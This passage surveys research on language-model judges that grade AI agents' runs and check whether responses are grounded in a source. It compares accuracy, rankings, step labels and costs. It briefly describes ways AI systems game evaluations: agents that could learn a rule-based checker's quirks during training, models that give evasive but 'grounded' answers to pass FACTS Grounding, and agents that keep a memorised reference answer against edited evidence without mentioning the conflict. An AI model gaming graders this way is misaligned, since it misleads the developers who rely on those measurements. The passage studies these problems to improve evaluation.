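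GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to rely on the last screenshot and overlook evidence that the agent had finished earlier. It also marked runs as failed when it didn't recognize what success looked like in an app, or when the change wasn't visible. Qwen2.5-VL often ignored conditions, such as the requirement that a parking lot be the nearest one, or accepted partly finished work. Both models sometimes passed a run because the final screen looked right, without checking the details.

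Evaluators can adjust a judge's strictness by combining several grading methods and changing how many must pass a run. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade each run with all six methods. Requiring at least three passes gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall, while requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. The better threshold depends on whether false passes or false fails do more harm.

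### Effects on rankings and training

Wang and colleagues tested whether more accurate judges also rank agents better. They ranked 24 agent-benchmark pairs by success rate, once with the human labels and once with each of the 30 judges' labels. Across the judges, how closely a judge's ranking matched the human one correlated at 0.90 with its F1, 0.89 with its accuracy and 0.00 with its precision. A very strict judge can have high precision while rejecting many good runs, which distorts the ranking if it rejects more of them from some agents than from others.

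The most accurate judge, the baseline with Gemini 3 Flash, ranked the entries much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.97. The success rates it estimated were off by an average of 6.4 points. Less accurate judges moved some entries by as many as 13 places in the ranking.

This ranking is easier than many that developers need. The human success rates ranged from 14% to 89%, partly because some benchmarks are easier than others, so even a mediocre judge could order many of the pairs. An average error of 6.4 points would matter much more when comparing two similar agents on one benchmark. Wang and colleagues also measured the judges' accuracy and their rankings on the same runs, which may make the two look more closely linked. Their choice of judge carried over reasonably well to other benchmarks. When they chose the best judge on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, it was on average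 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge there.

Judges can also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Wang and colleagues trained copies of a small phone agent on the easy tasks of AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks. Only the source of the reward differed:

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's best success rate |
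|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rule-based checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% |
| Baseline with GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| Baseline with GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% |
| Baseline with Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% |

More accurate judges produced better agents, and the ranking was the same on AndroidWorld's full set of 116 tasks. The rule-based checker's large lead may be overstated, because AndroidWorld's checker also graded the trained agents, and an agent that learned its quirks would have had an advantage.

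GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate graders, but GPT-5.2 gave fewer false passes. The agent trained on its grades scored 2.7 points higher when each agent was measured at its best point in training, but the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. False passes may be especially harmful in training because they reward the wrong behavior, but these results are weak evidence for that.

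### Why iPrefBench reports higher agreement

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement between a judge and people. The benchmark has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, and each request leaves out details that the agent must infer from the user's history or ask about. For a dinner reservation, for example, the agent may have to ask how many people are coming. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, grades about five criteria per task and passes the run only if the agent meets all of them.

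The first two kappas below follow from the precision and recall that the studies report:

| Judge and test | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning, 292 AgentRewardBench runs | 84% | 0.61 |
| Baseline with GPT-5-mini, 931 MobileJudgeBench runs | 91% | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 100 iPrefBench runs | 97% | 0.94 |

With 100 runs, the margin of error on 97% is about 92% to 99%, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. Newer models don't explain it either, since GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 are also recent and did much worse on AgentRewardBench. However, those two models were given less information than Ning and colleagues' judge, which saw every action and screenshot.

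Explicit criteria are a more likely explanation, but splitting a task into parts isn't enough by itself. A3's essential-states method has a model write sub-goals from the instruction, and it was among the least accurate methods in MobileJudgeBench. People checked the criteria in iPrefBench, which contain more information, and the judge also receives the user's profile and the intended details, such as a table for three at 7:30. The judge can compare these with the booking instead of guessing what would have satisfied the user.

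Such criteria probably also make human labels more consistent. On the other two benchmarks, pairs of people agreed on only 88 to 89% of runs, and a judge would be unlikely to match labels that inconsistent 97% of the time. Ning and colleagues didn't measure agreement between people directly, because their two annotators each labeled a separate set of 50 runs.

In *TALK, EVALUATE, DIAGNOSE*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for agents that talk to customers and call software tools. They rewrite the answer keys of existing benchmarks as "grading notes", such as "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N". They have GPT-4.1 check each note against the log of the conversation and tool calls several times, and take the majority verdict. An agent attempted one airline task 20 times, and the judge's repeated verdicts varied noticeably for only two of those attempts. Precise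 notes can evidently make a judge's verdicts consistent, though the verdicts may still be wrong.

The cases in iPrefBench may also be easier to grade. Where possible, iPrefBench uses intended details that differ from an app's default settings, so an agent that doesn't ask about them usually leaves a visibly wrong value. In its analysis of two agents, 84 to 89% of failed runs contained an error about the user's preferences or intentions. A judge that knows the right party size, for example, can spot a wrong one more easily than it can decide whether an agent's unusual route through an unfamiliar app achieved the goal.

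The way the study counts successes raises agreement too. On single criteria, the judge and the annotators agreed 95.7% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, about one run in five would contain at least one:

$$1 - 0.957^{5} \approx 0.20$$

Yet the judge and annotators disagreed on the overall result of only three runs in 100. When an agent clearly fails one criterion, the run fails even if they disagree about the others. Most runs on this benchmark fail, since even the best agent succeeded on only 48% of tasks. Agreement on whole tasks would probably be lower for an agent that usually succeeds, because wrongly marking one criterion as failed would then change the result.

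The intended details seem the most important of these factors, because they help both the judge and the annotators. But none of these studies ran the same judge on the same trajectories with and without those details, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge that reads only a trajectory can't look up missing evidence. The experts who labeled AgentRewardBench could open the websites when the screenshots weren't enough, so some of their labels may rest on facts that no judge had.

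Some newer judges can act in the environment themselves. Wang and colleagues describe two such methods, ProRe and VAGEN, in which the judge operates the app to collect evidence. They also cite AJ-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that tests such judges on web search, data systems and desktop programs. In the cereal task, such a judge could open the shop's order history and see that there was no order, regardless of what the agent wrote. This would help most when screenshots don't show a change or when the final screen wrongly suggests success.

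When a judge inspects the environment, the environment has to stay as the agent left it. That is easy to arrange in a simulator but not on a live website, where prices and stock change. The judge's own clicks can also alter the evidence, so it is safer to give the judge a copy of the environment. Because the judge is also acting as an agent, it can open the wrong page or misread what it finds.

The final state also doesn't show everything that happened. If an agent bought the wrong cereal, canceled the order and then bought the right one, the user may still have paid a cancellation fee. To catch this, the judge needs the trajectory as well as access to the shop.

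## Judging the individual steps of an agent's run

An agent can reach the right result by a bad route. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that earned a perfect score for its result, although the agent had spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before it came across the answer. A check of the final state can't distinguish this run from a direct one, and an agent that succeeds by luck may fail next time. Such a check also gives an agent that fails at the first of nine subgoals the same zero as one that fails at the last.

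A step judge instead labels the subgoal, feasibility and progress of each step, and may also have to find where an error began.

### Labels for a short run

The annotation guidelines of *OSWorld-Pro* include a task with four subgoals: (1) open Presentation.PPT, (2) add a slide at the end, (3) title it "Closing remarks" and (4) save the file as Presentation V2.PPT. The table shows the benchmark's four labels applied to an invented run.

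| Step | Subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the folder that contains the file | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Double-clicks the file, which opens | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selects the last slide | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clicks "New Slide" | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scrolls up and down to check the new slide | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Types "Closing remarks" in the title box | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
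| Presses Ctrl+S, which overwrites the original file | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Opens the "Save As" window | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saves the file under the new name | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the guidelines, checking work already done doesn't count as progress, and "completed" applies only to the step that first achieves the subgoal. If a subgoal is infeasible, for example because a required file is missing, a step toward it can't count as progress or completion.

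The final version of the new file is correct, so a check of that file would pass. But the agent also changed the original presentation, which the user didn't ask for. The step labels show that pressing Ctrl+S didn't help, but the harmless scrolling has the same labels. A judge needs a separate label for side effects to record the damage, and the judges tested on AgentRewardBench were poor at detecting side effects.

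### OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, and the agents' runs average 55 steps. A language model divided each task into subgoals, and people corrected the lists and discarded unclear tasks. An annotator then gave every step the four labels, for over 67,000 labels in all. A reviewer labeled the same run without seeing the annotator's work, and if the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps, the annotator had to revise the labels. Before any discussion, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.99 for the targeted subgoal, 0.85 for feasibility, 0.87 for progress and 0.94 for completion.

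The judge receives the whole run in one request, with the agent's reasoning, action and screenshot for every step, and returns all the labels together. Some requests reached 500 MB, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle them, so the study has no results for Claude, Gemini or open-weight judges. The next table compares labels from the three GPT-5.6 models with the reviewers' independent labels. The models are listed from largest to smallest, and all ran at maximum reasoning effort. The first five rows are macro-F1 scores.

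| Measure | People | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted subgoal | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Average of the four step labels | 95.4 | 82.0 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| Subgoals with the right final status (%) | 95.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| Task score | 96.0 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 89.6 |

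The task score is 100 minus the average error in estimating the share of subgoals that the agent completed. Sol's estimates were therefore off by 7 points on average, and people's by 4.

Sol nearly matched people at identifying subgoals but was much worse at judging feasibility. Annotators labeled 15.3% of steps infeasible and Sol labeled only 5.1%, so it caught at most a third of the steps they flagged. The researchers suspect that feasibility is more subjective. For example, an option that seems to be missing may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. But people agreed well with each other about feasibility, so subjectivity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

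The judge's instructions may also have contributed. Its prompt includes the annotators' rule for choosing a subgoal almost word for word, but asks only for "Yes or No" on the other three labels, without the definitions the annotators had. A judge that counts double-checking as progress would lose points under a definition it wasn't given. Missing definitions don't fully explain the results either, because the judge did well on completion, which the prompt doesn't define.

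The completion score also somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy. The researchers scored each label only on steps where the judge had got the previous label right, so the completion score leaves out steps where the judge was wrong about feasibility or progress.

Sol still got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right. A subgoal counts as completed if the judge marks completion at any step, so mistakes about progress along the way don't affect the result. A judge that marked every subgoal as completed would be right about 65% of the time. Sol is therefore more reliable for measuring how far an agent got than for identifying which steps were wasted.

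The benchmark's main results are harder to get right because they give the share of tasks on which an agent completed every feasible subgoal. Seven leading models scored between 70.8% and 77.7%. As with rubrics that require every criterion to pass, errors on 6% of subgoals could lead to many misjudged tasks, so a difference of a point or two doesn't establish which agent is better.

### Size, effort and cost in OSWorld-Pro

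The costs below are for judging all 305 runs.

| Judge | Reasoning effort | Average step score | Subgoals right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | None | 74.8 | 83.8% | $189 |
| Sol | Medium | 80.1 | 92.9% | $199 |
| Sol | Maximum | 82.0 | 94.1% | $250 |
| Terra | None | 77.2 | 91.5% | $95 |
| Terra | Low | 75.6 | 89.1% | $98 |
| Terra | Maximum | 80.9 | 93.9% | $155 |
| Luna | None | 71.0 | 84.3% | $10 |
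| Luna | Maximum | 75.7 | 91.2% | $15 |

Larger models did better at maximum effort, but Sol was only slightly ahead of Terra. Raising a smaller model's effort was often better value than choosing a larger model. Terra at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less, while Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price. In early tests, repeated runs of a judge differed by up to 0.6 points, so Terra's small lead in the first comparison may be partly noise.

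More reasoning effort didn't help with every label. For Sol, going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised the completion score from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered the feasibility score from 67.5 to 61.9, because the model labeled fewer steps infeasible. Terra also did better without reasoning than with low effort. The researchers suggest that a small reasoning budget may cut the model's thinking short, but they didn't test this.

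Maximum effort increased Sol's cost by only about a third, since most of the cost comes from reading the screenshots.

### Finding an error and locating it

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, study judges that look for errors in an agent's goals, plans and actions. The study used 117 runs of a web research agent, in which the experts behind an existing dataset had marked 570 errors. Six judges, each Claude Sonnet 4 with a different prompt, scored one dimension each from 0 to 3. The researchers used 58 runs to develop the prompts and 59 to test them. The last column shows how often the judge and a person agreed on the test runs after the researchers merged the two middle scores.

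| Dimension | Kappa, development | Kappa, test | Agreement, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 0.64 | 0.52 | 88.1% |
| Efficiency | 0.73 | 0.76 | 35.6% |
| Following the plan | 0.82 | 0.77 | 86.4% |
| Quality of the plan | 0.71 | 0.50 | 69.5% |
| Choice of tools | 0.86 | 0.86 | 86.8% |
| Use of tools | 0.66 | 0.67 | 72.5% |

In the same study, the people's agreement rate with each other was 0.70 on the development runs and 0.67 on the test runs. This rate isn't a kappa for each dimension, so it can't show on which dimensions the judges came closest to the level of human agreement.

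The efficiency results look contradictory because kappa was 0.76 and raw agreement was 35.6%, but ordinary kappa can't be higher than raw agreement. The kappas may give credit for near misses, since 94.9% of the efficiency scores were within one point of the human score. This makes them hard to compare with kappas from other studies. With only 59 test runs, small differences between dimensions could also be due to chance.

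Together, the six judges found 267 of the 281 errors in the test runs (95.0%) and identified the exact step for 241 (85.8%). A single judge looking for every kind of error found 154 (54.8%) and located 138 (49.1%). Without a description of how the agent worked, the single judge found almost as many errors but located only 87 (31%), so the description evidently helped it locate errors more than find them.

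Noticing a problem can be much easier than finding where it began. The tool-use judge detected 96.9% of the errors in its area but located only 40.6%. A developer could use this judge to choose runs for a person to read, but the step it flags would often be misleading.

The high detection rate also depends on what counts as finding an error. People checked whether the judges' comments covered each marked error. When a stricter language model checked instead, the detection rate for tool use fell from 96.9% to 78.6%.

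Jia and colleagues report precision too, but their figures are consistent only if the calculation covers just the 281 marked errors. In that calculation, a false alarm is an error that belonged to another judge's dimension. The figures therefore don't show how often the judges criticized sound steps, which six judges have more chances to do than one.

### ClawTrack's scores for each turn

Wu and colleagues give each turn of a run a score instead of yes-or-no labels. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, uses a rubric written for the task to rate four qualities from 0 to 1: whether the turn serves the goal ($g$), whether it is efficient ($e$), how well it uses the available information ($i$) and whether the agent verifies its results ($v$). The turn's score is

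$$s = g\,(0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)$$

Multiplying by $g$ means that efficient work toward the wrong goal earns little. In one run, the agent had to find the dimensions of a fish bag in a university paper and calculate its volume:

| Turn | $g$ | $e$ | $i$ | $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the paper | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
| Opens a relevant page but extracts only part of the information | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
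| Opens an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
| Opens the right source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| Compares it with other sources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| Gives the correct answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

The average is 0.662, and without the irrelevant page it would be 0.78. ClawTrack passes a run only if its result scores at least 0.75 and its process at least 0.60, so this run passes despite the irrelevant page.

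To test the judge, three experts scored 50 turns from 25 tasks. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the experts' average and a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.87 among the experts. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because averaging the experts' scores removes some of their individual errors.

Agreement was lowest on whether the agent had verified its results, with a correlation of 0.89, and highest on whether the turn served the goal, at 0.92. With 50 turns, the margins of error are roughly 0.81 to 0.93 and 0.87 to 0.96, respectively, so the true order could be different.

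Wu and colleagues also conclude that agents are systematically weak at verifying results. But on every turn of the fish-bag run except the last, the judge gave verification 0.5, the score they describe as the default for turns before the end. That default would lower even a careful agent's average, so the conclusion is less secure than the judge's agreement with people suggests.

Training provides better evidence that the step scores are useful. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of each of three open-weight models, one on 5,000 successful runs chosen at random and the other on the 5,000 successful runs with the highest process scores. The copies trained on the highest-scoring runs had average result scores 0.08 to 0.09 higher. They also passed a larger share of tasks, but that is weaker evidence because passing depends partly on the judge that selected their training runs.

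### Why agreement varies between studies

In other studies, agreement on step labels ranges from near perfect to little better than chance. Chong and colleagues gave their judge precise notes about what an agent should do. They report kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater on individual subgoals, though they counted ambiguous cases as agreement. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to label what an agent was doing at each step. The model's kappas with one human rater ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 across four kinds of behavior. The model identified planning in 22 of the 56 steps, while the human rater identified it in 11.

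Some of this difference comes from the labels. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81 on broad types of action but only 0.44 on finer subtypes. A judge that scores 0.44 on such subtypes may be doing about as well as a person.

How well a judge agrees with people may also depend on what it is shown. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that worked step by step agreed with people at a kappa of 0.51 to 0.61. One that saw the full record agreed with them more, mainly because it was less lenient.

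### Trajectories with planted faults

Measuring agreement with human labels tests a judge only on faults that occur in the sampled runs and that people notice. Jia and colleagues' judges sometimes found real errors that the original annotators had missed. A developer can avoid this limitation by planting a fault, so that the developer knows the right verdict in advance.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) takes a good run, damages a copy, and asks the judge which of the two is better, showing the pair in both orders. The examples below are based on a run in which an agent looks up the weather in Paris.

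| Change to the copy | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrupt the value of an argument | The agent requests the weather in "siraP" |
| Replace a tool with another from the run | The agent calls a calendar tool for the weather |
| Insert a call to an undefined tool | The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist |
| Remove a required argument | The agent requests the weather but names no city |
| Add a meaningless argument | The request includes a field that the tool doesn't have |
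| Remove a step before the end | The agent answers without an earlier reasoning step |
| Change what a tool returned | The tool returns 25°C, but the agent answers 15°C |
| Cut the run off halfway | The agent never answers |
| Repeat steps | The agent looks up the same weather three times |

The last change makes the worse run longer, so it tests whether a judge favors longer runs. The changes that add wrong arguments or a call to an undefined tool test whether a judge checks the tool calls themselves or relies on a plausible account of them. A judge could agree with people on most ordinary runs and still miss every call to an undefined tool, because such calls are rare.

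KC defines these tests but reports results only for written answers, graded by the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, so its results don't show how well any judge notices damaged trajectories. Some of the changes may be harmless, since a tool might ignore a meaningless argument. And a judge that spots a fault when it can compare the damaged run with the good one might miss the same fault when it sees only the damaged run.

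### Editing the evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edit the data that an agent analyzes and then rerun the agent. Their main test uses 18 multiple-choice questions about data on individual cells. For each question, they make one version of the data that leaves the evidence intact, one that removes it, and one that reverses it so that it supports a different option.

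For one question, agents must name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The reference answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted that gene from the data, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The researchers then swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7. Across all the agents, only 5 of 16 runs ended with the answer changed to PAX7. In the other 11, the agents kept PECAM1, and the benchmark gave them full credit.

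The researchers had two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, score shortened records of the runs from 0 to 10. They then calculated the probability that a run that followed the reversed evidence would score higher than one that didn't. This probability would be close to 1 for a judge that rewarded following the evidence, and 0.5 for a judge whose scores didn't depend on it. It was 0.12 for Opus and 0.10 for GPT-5.6-Sol, so both usually gave higher scores to the runs that didn't follow the evidence. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because edits that left the evidence intact hardly changed the scores.

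The judges had the original reference answer and weren't told that the data had been edited. Their low scores therefore show only that they gave the reference answer more weight than the analysis, not that they can't follow an analysis. With a different prompt, which stated that matching the reference wasn't enough, their scores rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

Keeping the original answer can be reasonable, since a biologist might distrust data that contradict well-established findings. But in most of the runs where the agent kept it, the agent never mentioned a conflict.

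Comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed this problem, because with the original prompt they agreed perfectly on which answers were correct, and their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.91. Comparing them with human labels based on the same reference answers might not have revealed it either.

Zhang and Li also argue, more generally, that two agents could produce identical trajectories on the original data even though only one would change its answer if the evidence changed. Any person or model that reads only those trajectories has to give both agents the same score. Telling them apart requires another run on different data. That takes a lot of work, because the researchers had to build and check each edited dataset by hand and run every agent on every version.

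## Checking whether claims are supported by a source

A groundedness judge compares a response with a source, so it can fail a true claim that the source doesn't support and pass a false claim that the source does support. In an example from *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), the source mentions a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid but doesn't name the asteroid.

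| Claim in a summary | Supported by the source | True |
|---|---|---|
| A Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid | Yes | Yes |
| It landed on Ryugu | No | Yes |
| It landed on Bennu | No | No |

A claim can also be supported but false if the source is wrong, like a page that repeats South Korea's old fire code.

People and model judges don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and one person labeled claims that models made from short geographic briefs. They agreed on 85.0% of the labels (kappa 0.69). In 88 of the disputed cases, the person accepted a general statement as an inference from the brief, while Claude classed it as knowledge the model had recalled. One example is the statement that convenience stores sell little fresh produce.

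### Whole responses and separate claims

A judge can read the source and the whole response and return one verdict. Alternatively, a model can split the response into short claims, the judge can check each one against the source, and a program can combine the verdicts. This second method resembles grading by rubric.

Another example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues shows the difference. The source says that Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, were part of the Apollo 11 mission, which launched on July 16, 1969, and that they landed on the Moon four days later. The summary says that on July 16, 1969, Armstrong and Aldrin, both 39, took part in the mission and landed on the Moon. A judge that grades the whole summary should fail it. A judge that grades separate claims might return this:

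| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and Aldrin took part in Apollo 11 | Supported |
| Aldrin was 39 | Supported |
| Armstrong was 39 | Contradicted, he was 38 |
| They landed on the Moon on July 16, 1969 | Contradicted, they landed four days later |

If the score is the share of supported claims, the summary would score 0.5. But if the model had split the last claim into "The mission began on July 16, 1969" and "They landed on the Moon", the source would support both. The check would then miss the wrong landing date, because neither claim links the date to the landing.

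Splitting can also leave a claim that can't be understood on its own, such as "He was 39". In *TriQua* (2026), a judge reads each fact by itself and looks for pronouns and other words that depend on the original text. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model rewrite a sentence to stand alone before splitting it, and lets it give up if it can't. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the split but scores the evidence against the full original claim.

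Unclear claims may be fairly rare. A manual check of 410 split claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found 13 that needed the surrounding text and one that misstated the response. It also found that three claims were missing. But checking claims one at a time could easily miss a lost link like the one in the Apollo example.

Splitting a summary into facts also doesn't seem to make strong models better at finding errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models to list every unsupported statement in a summary. The models' average F1 was 0.60 when they reasoned freely about the whole summary and 0.55 when they first split it into facts.

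Asking for a single verdict can be far worse, though. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven prompts on about 400 human-labeled responses. With a prompt that asked for one verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o passed 93.5% of the ungrounded responses. When another prompt had it quote evidence for each sentence in turn, it passed only 32.3%, but the share of grounded responses it wrongly failed rose from 1.2% to 17.2%.

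The sentence-by-sentence prompt makes the judge check every part of the response with the full response in context, which may be why it helped when splitting the response didn't. The judge gives each sentence one of four labels. If the source says only that apples are red and bananas are yellow, "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The best prompt depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly failed 35% of grounded responses with this prompt and did better with a less rigid one.

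### FACTS Grounding

Jacovi and colleagues ran these tests to choose judges for FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark of 1,719 requests. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer using only that document. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

A model could exploit this rule by saying very little. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges", which is grounded but useless. The judges therefore also check whether the response addresses the request, and evasive responses fail. This lowered scores by 1 to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The filter was lenient because it rejected a response only if all three judges called it evasive. The published error rates from a separate test of 450 responses appear to mean that each judge recognized only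 19 to 37% of the evasive ones.

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the second version, Cheng and colleagues replaced them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the prompt. They compared the candidates on 320 responses that people had rated. The reported precision and recall imply that 252 of these were grounded and 68 were not. The counts below are derived from the same figures, except for the first row, which shows a hypothetical judge for comparison.

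| Judge | Grounded responses passed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Accuracy | F1, grounded | F1, ungrounded | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 252 | 0 | 78.8% | 88.1 | 0 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 249 | 10 | 80.9% | 89.1 | 24.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 234 | 19 | 79.1% | 87.5 | 36.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 183 | 46 | 71.6% | 80.1 | 50.3 | 65.2 |
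| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 210 | 33 | 75.9% | 84.5 | 46.2 | 65.3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the judges tested, although it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. A judge could miss most of these and still have high accuracy because nearly four in five responses were grounded. With the new prompt, GPT-5 caught more than four times as many ungrounded responses as Gemini, but its accuracy was lower because it also failed 69 grounded ones. Accuracy was also misleading in the first version's test, where GPT-4o with the single-verdict prompt scored 84.7%, the same as a judge that passed every response would have.

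Even the best macro-F1, 65.3, is low. With the new prompt, GPT-5 marked 115 responses as ungrounded, but people agreed on only 46 of them, so a developer using it to find ungrounded responses would mostly be reading grounded ones. The gap between the two chosen judges is negligible on a set this small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt was close behind at 64.9.

The benchmark's score before the evasiveness filter is the average of the two judges' pass rates. On the test set, people passed 78.8% of responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash 76.6% and GPT-5 64.1%. Gemini's rate is close to the human one mainly because its 35 false passes nearly cancel its 42 false fails. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports a similar result for an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 gave the assistant an average groundedness score of 1.67 out of 2 and people gave it 1.63, but the kappa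 between them on individual answers was only 0.40. An accurate average is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell which answers are grounded.

### FaithBench and FaithJudge

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison from Vectara, which sells tools for detecting unsupported claims and publishes a small detector called HHEM. The paper tests general models and trained detectors on four sets of summaries that people had labeled. The general models received instructions but no graded examples (zero-shot), and they graded whole summaries with the sentence-by-sentence prompt from FACTS Grounding. The table shows balanced accuracy.

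| Judge or detector | Average of four datasets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.4% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7B, trained detector, whole summaries | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110M, trained detector, separate claims | 67.1% | 66.7% |

The highest average was 77.4%, which GPT-4o reached with a different prompt. Small trained detectors did well for their size. Bespoke-MiniCheck scored far higher than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, and close to a Llama model ten times larger. HHEM outscored Qwen2.5-7B with about a sixtieth of the parameters, though it was trained on part of one of the four datasets. Such detectors are also cheap to run. The 8-billion-parameter detector in *FaithLens* (2025) cost less than a hundredth as much as GPT-5.2.

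FaithBench is deliberately hard. It uses 75 articles on which detectors, including HHEM and a GPT-4o judge, often disagreed, and includes ten models' summaries of each. Low scores on it don't show how these detectors perform on ordinary summaries.

Tamber and colleagues then tested FaithJudge, a method that adds the other nine summaries of the same article to the judge's prompt, along with the errors that people marked in each. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%, and GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 79.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, didn't improve. With FaithJudge, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 summaries that contained unwanted errors and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones.

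These results leave out 151 summaries with less clear labels. In 84 of them, people marked the added information as "benign", meaning true but absent from the article. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84. All 50 would be false passes under a strict definition of groundedness.

The examples probably help by showing how strict the annotators were and which details of the article other models got wrong. The second benefit requires that people have already graded summaries of the same article, so FaithJudge suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles, but a developer can't use it in the same way on a new document. Vectara has a commercial interest in these results because it uses FaithJudge for a public leaderboard, but the study reports that the company's own HHEM is often wrong.

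### Results for newer judges

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-Sol on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers and business descriptions that models wrote from supplied sources. People had found unsupported or contradictory content in 35% of these responses. The study also tested decision models, which return only probabilities. The last column shows the share of all responses that each judge would report as ungrounded, calculated from its error rates.

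| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed | Cost | Share judged ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 | 52% |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 | 37% |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 | 26% |

GPT-6-Sol and Perplexity Decider have almost the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-6-Sol would report twice as many ungrounded responses. GPT-6-Sol is the better choice if a person will review everything it flags, and Perplexity Decider if each flag leads to an automatic rejection.

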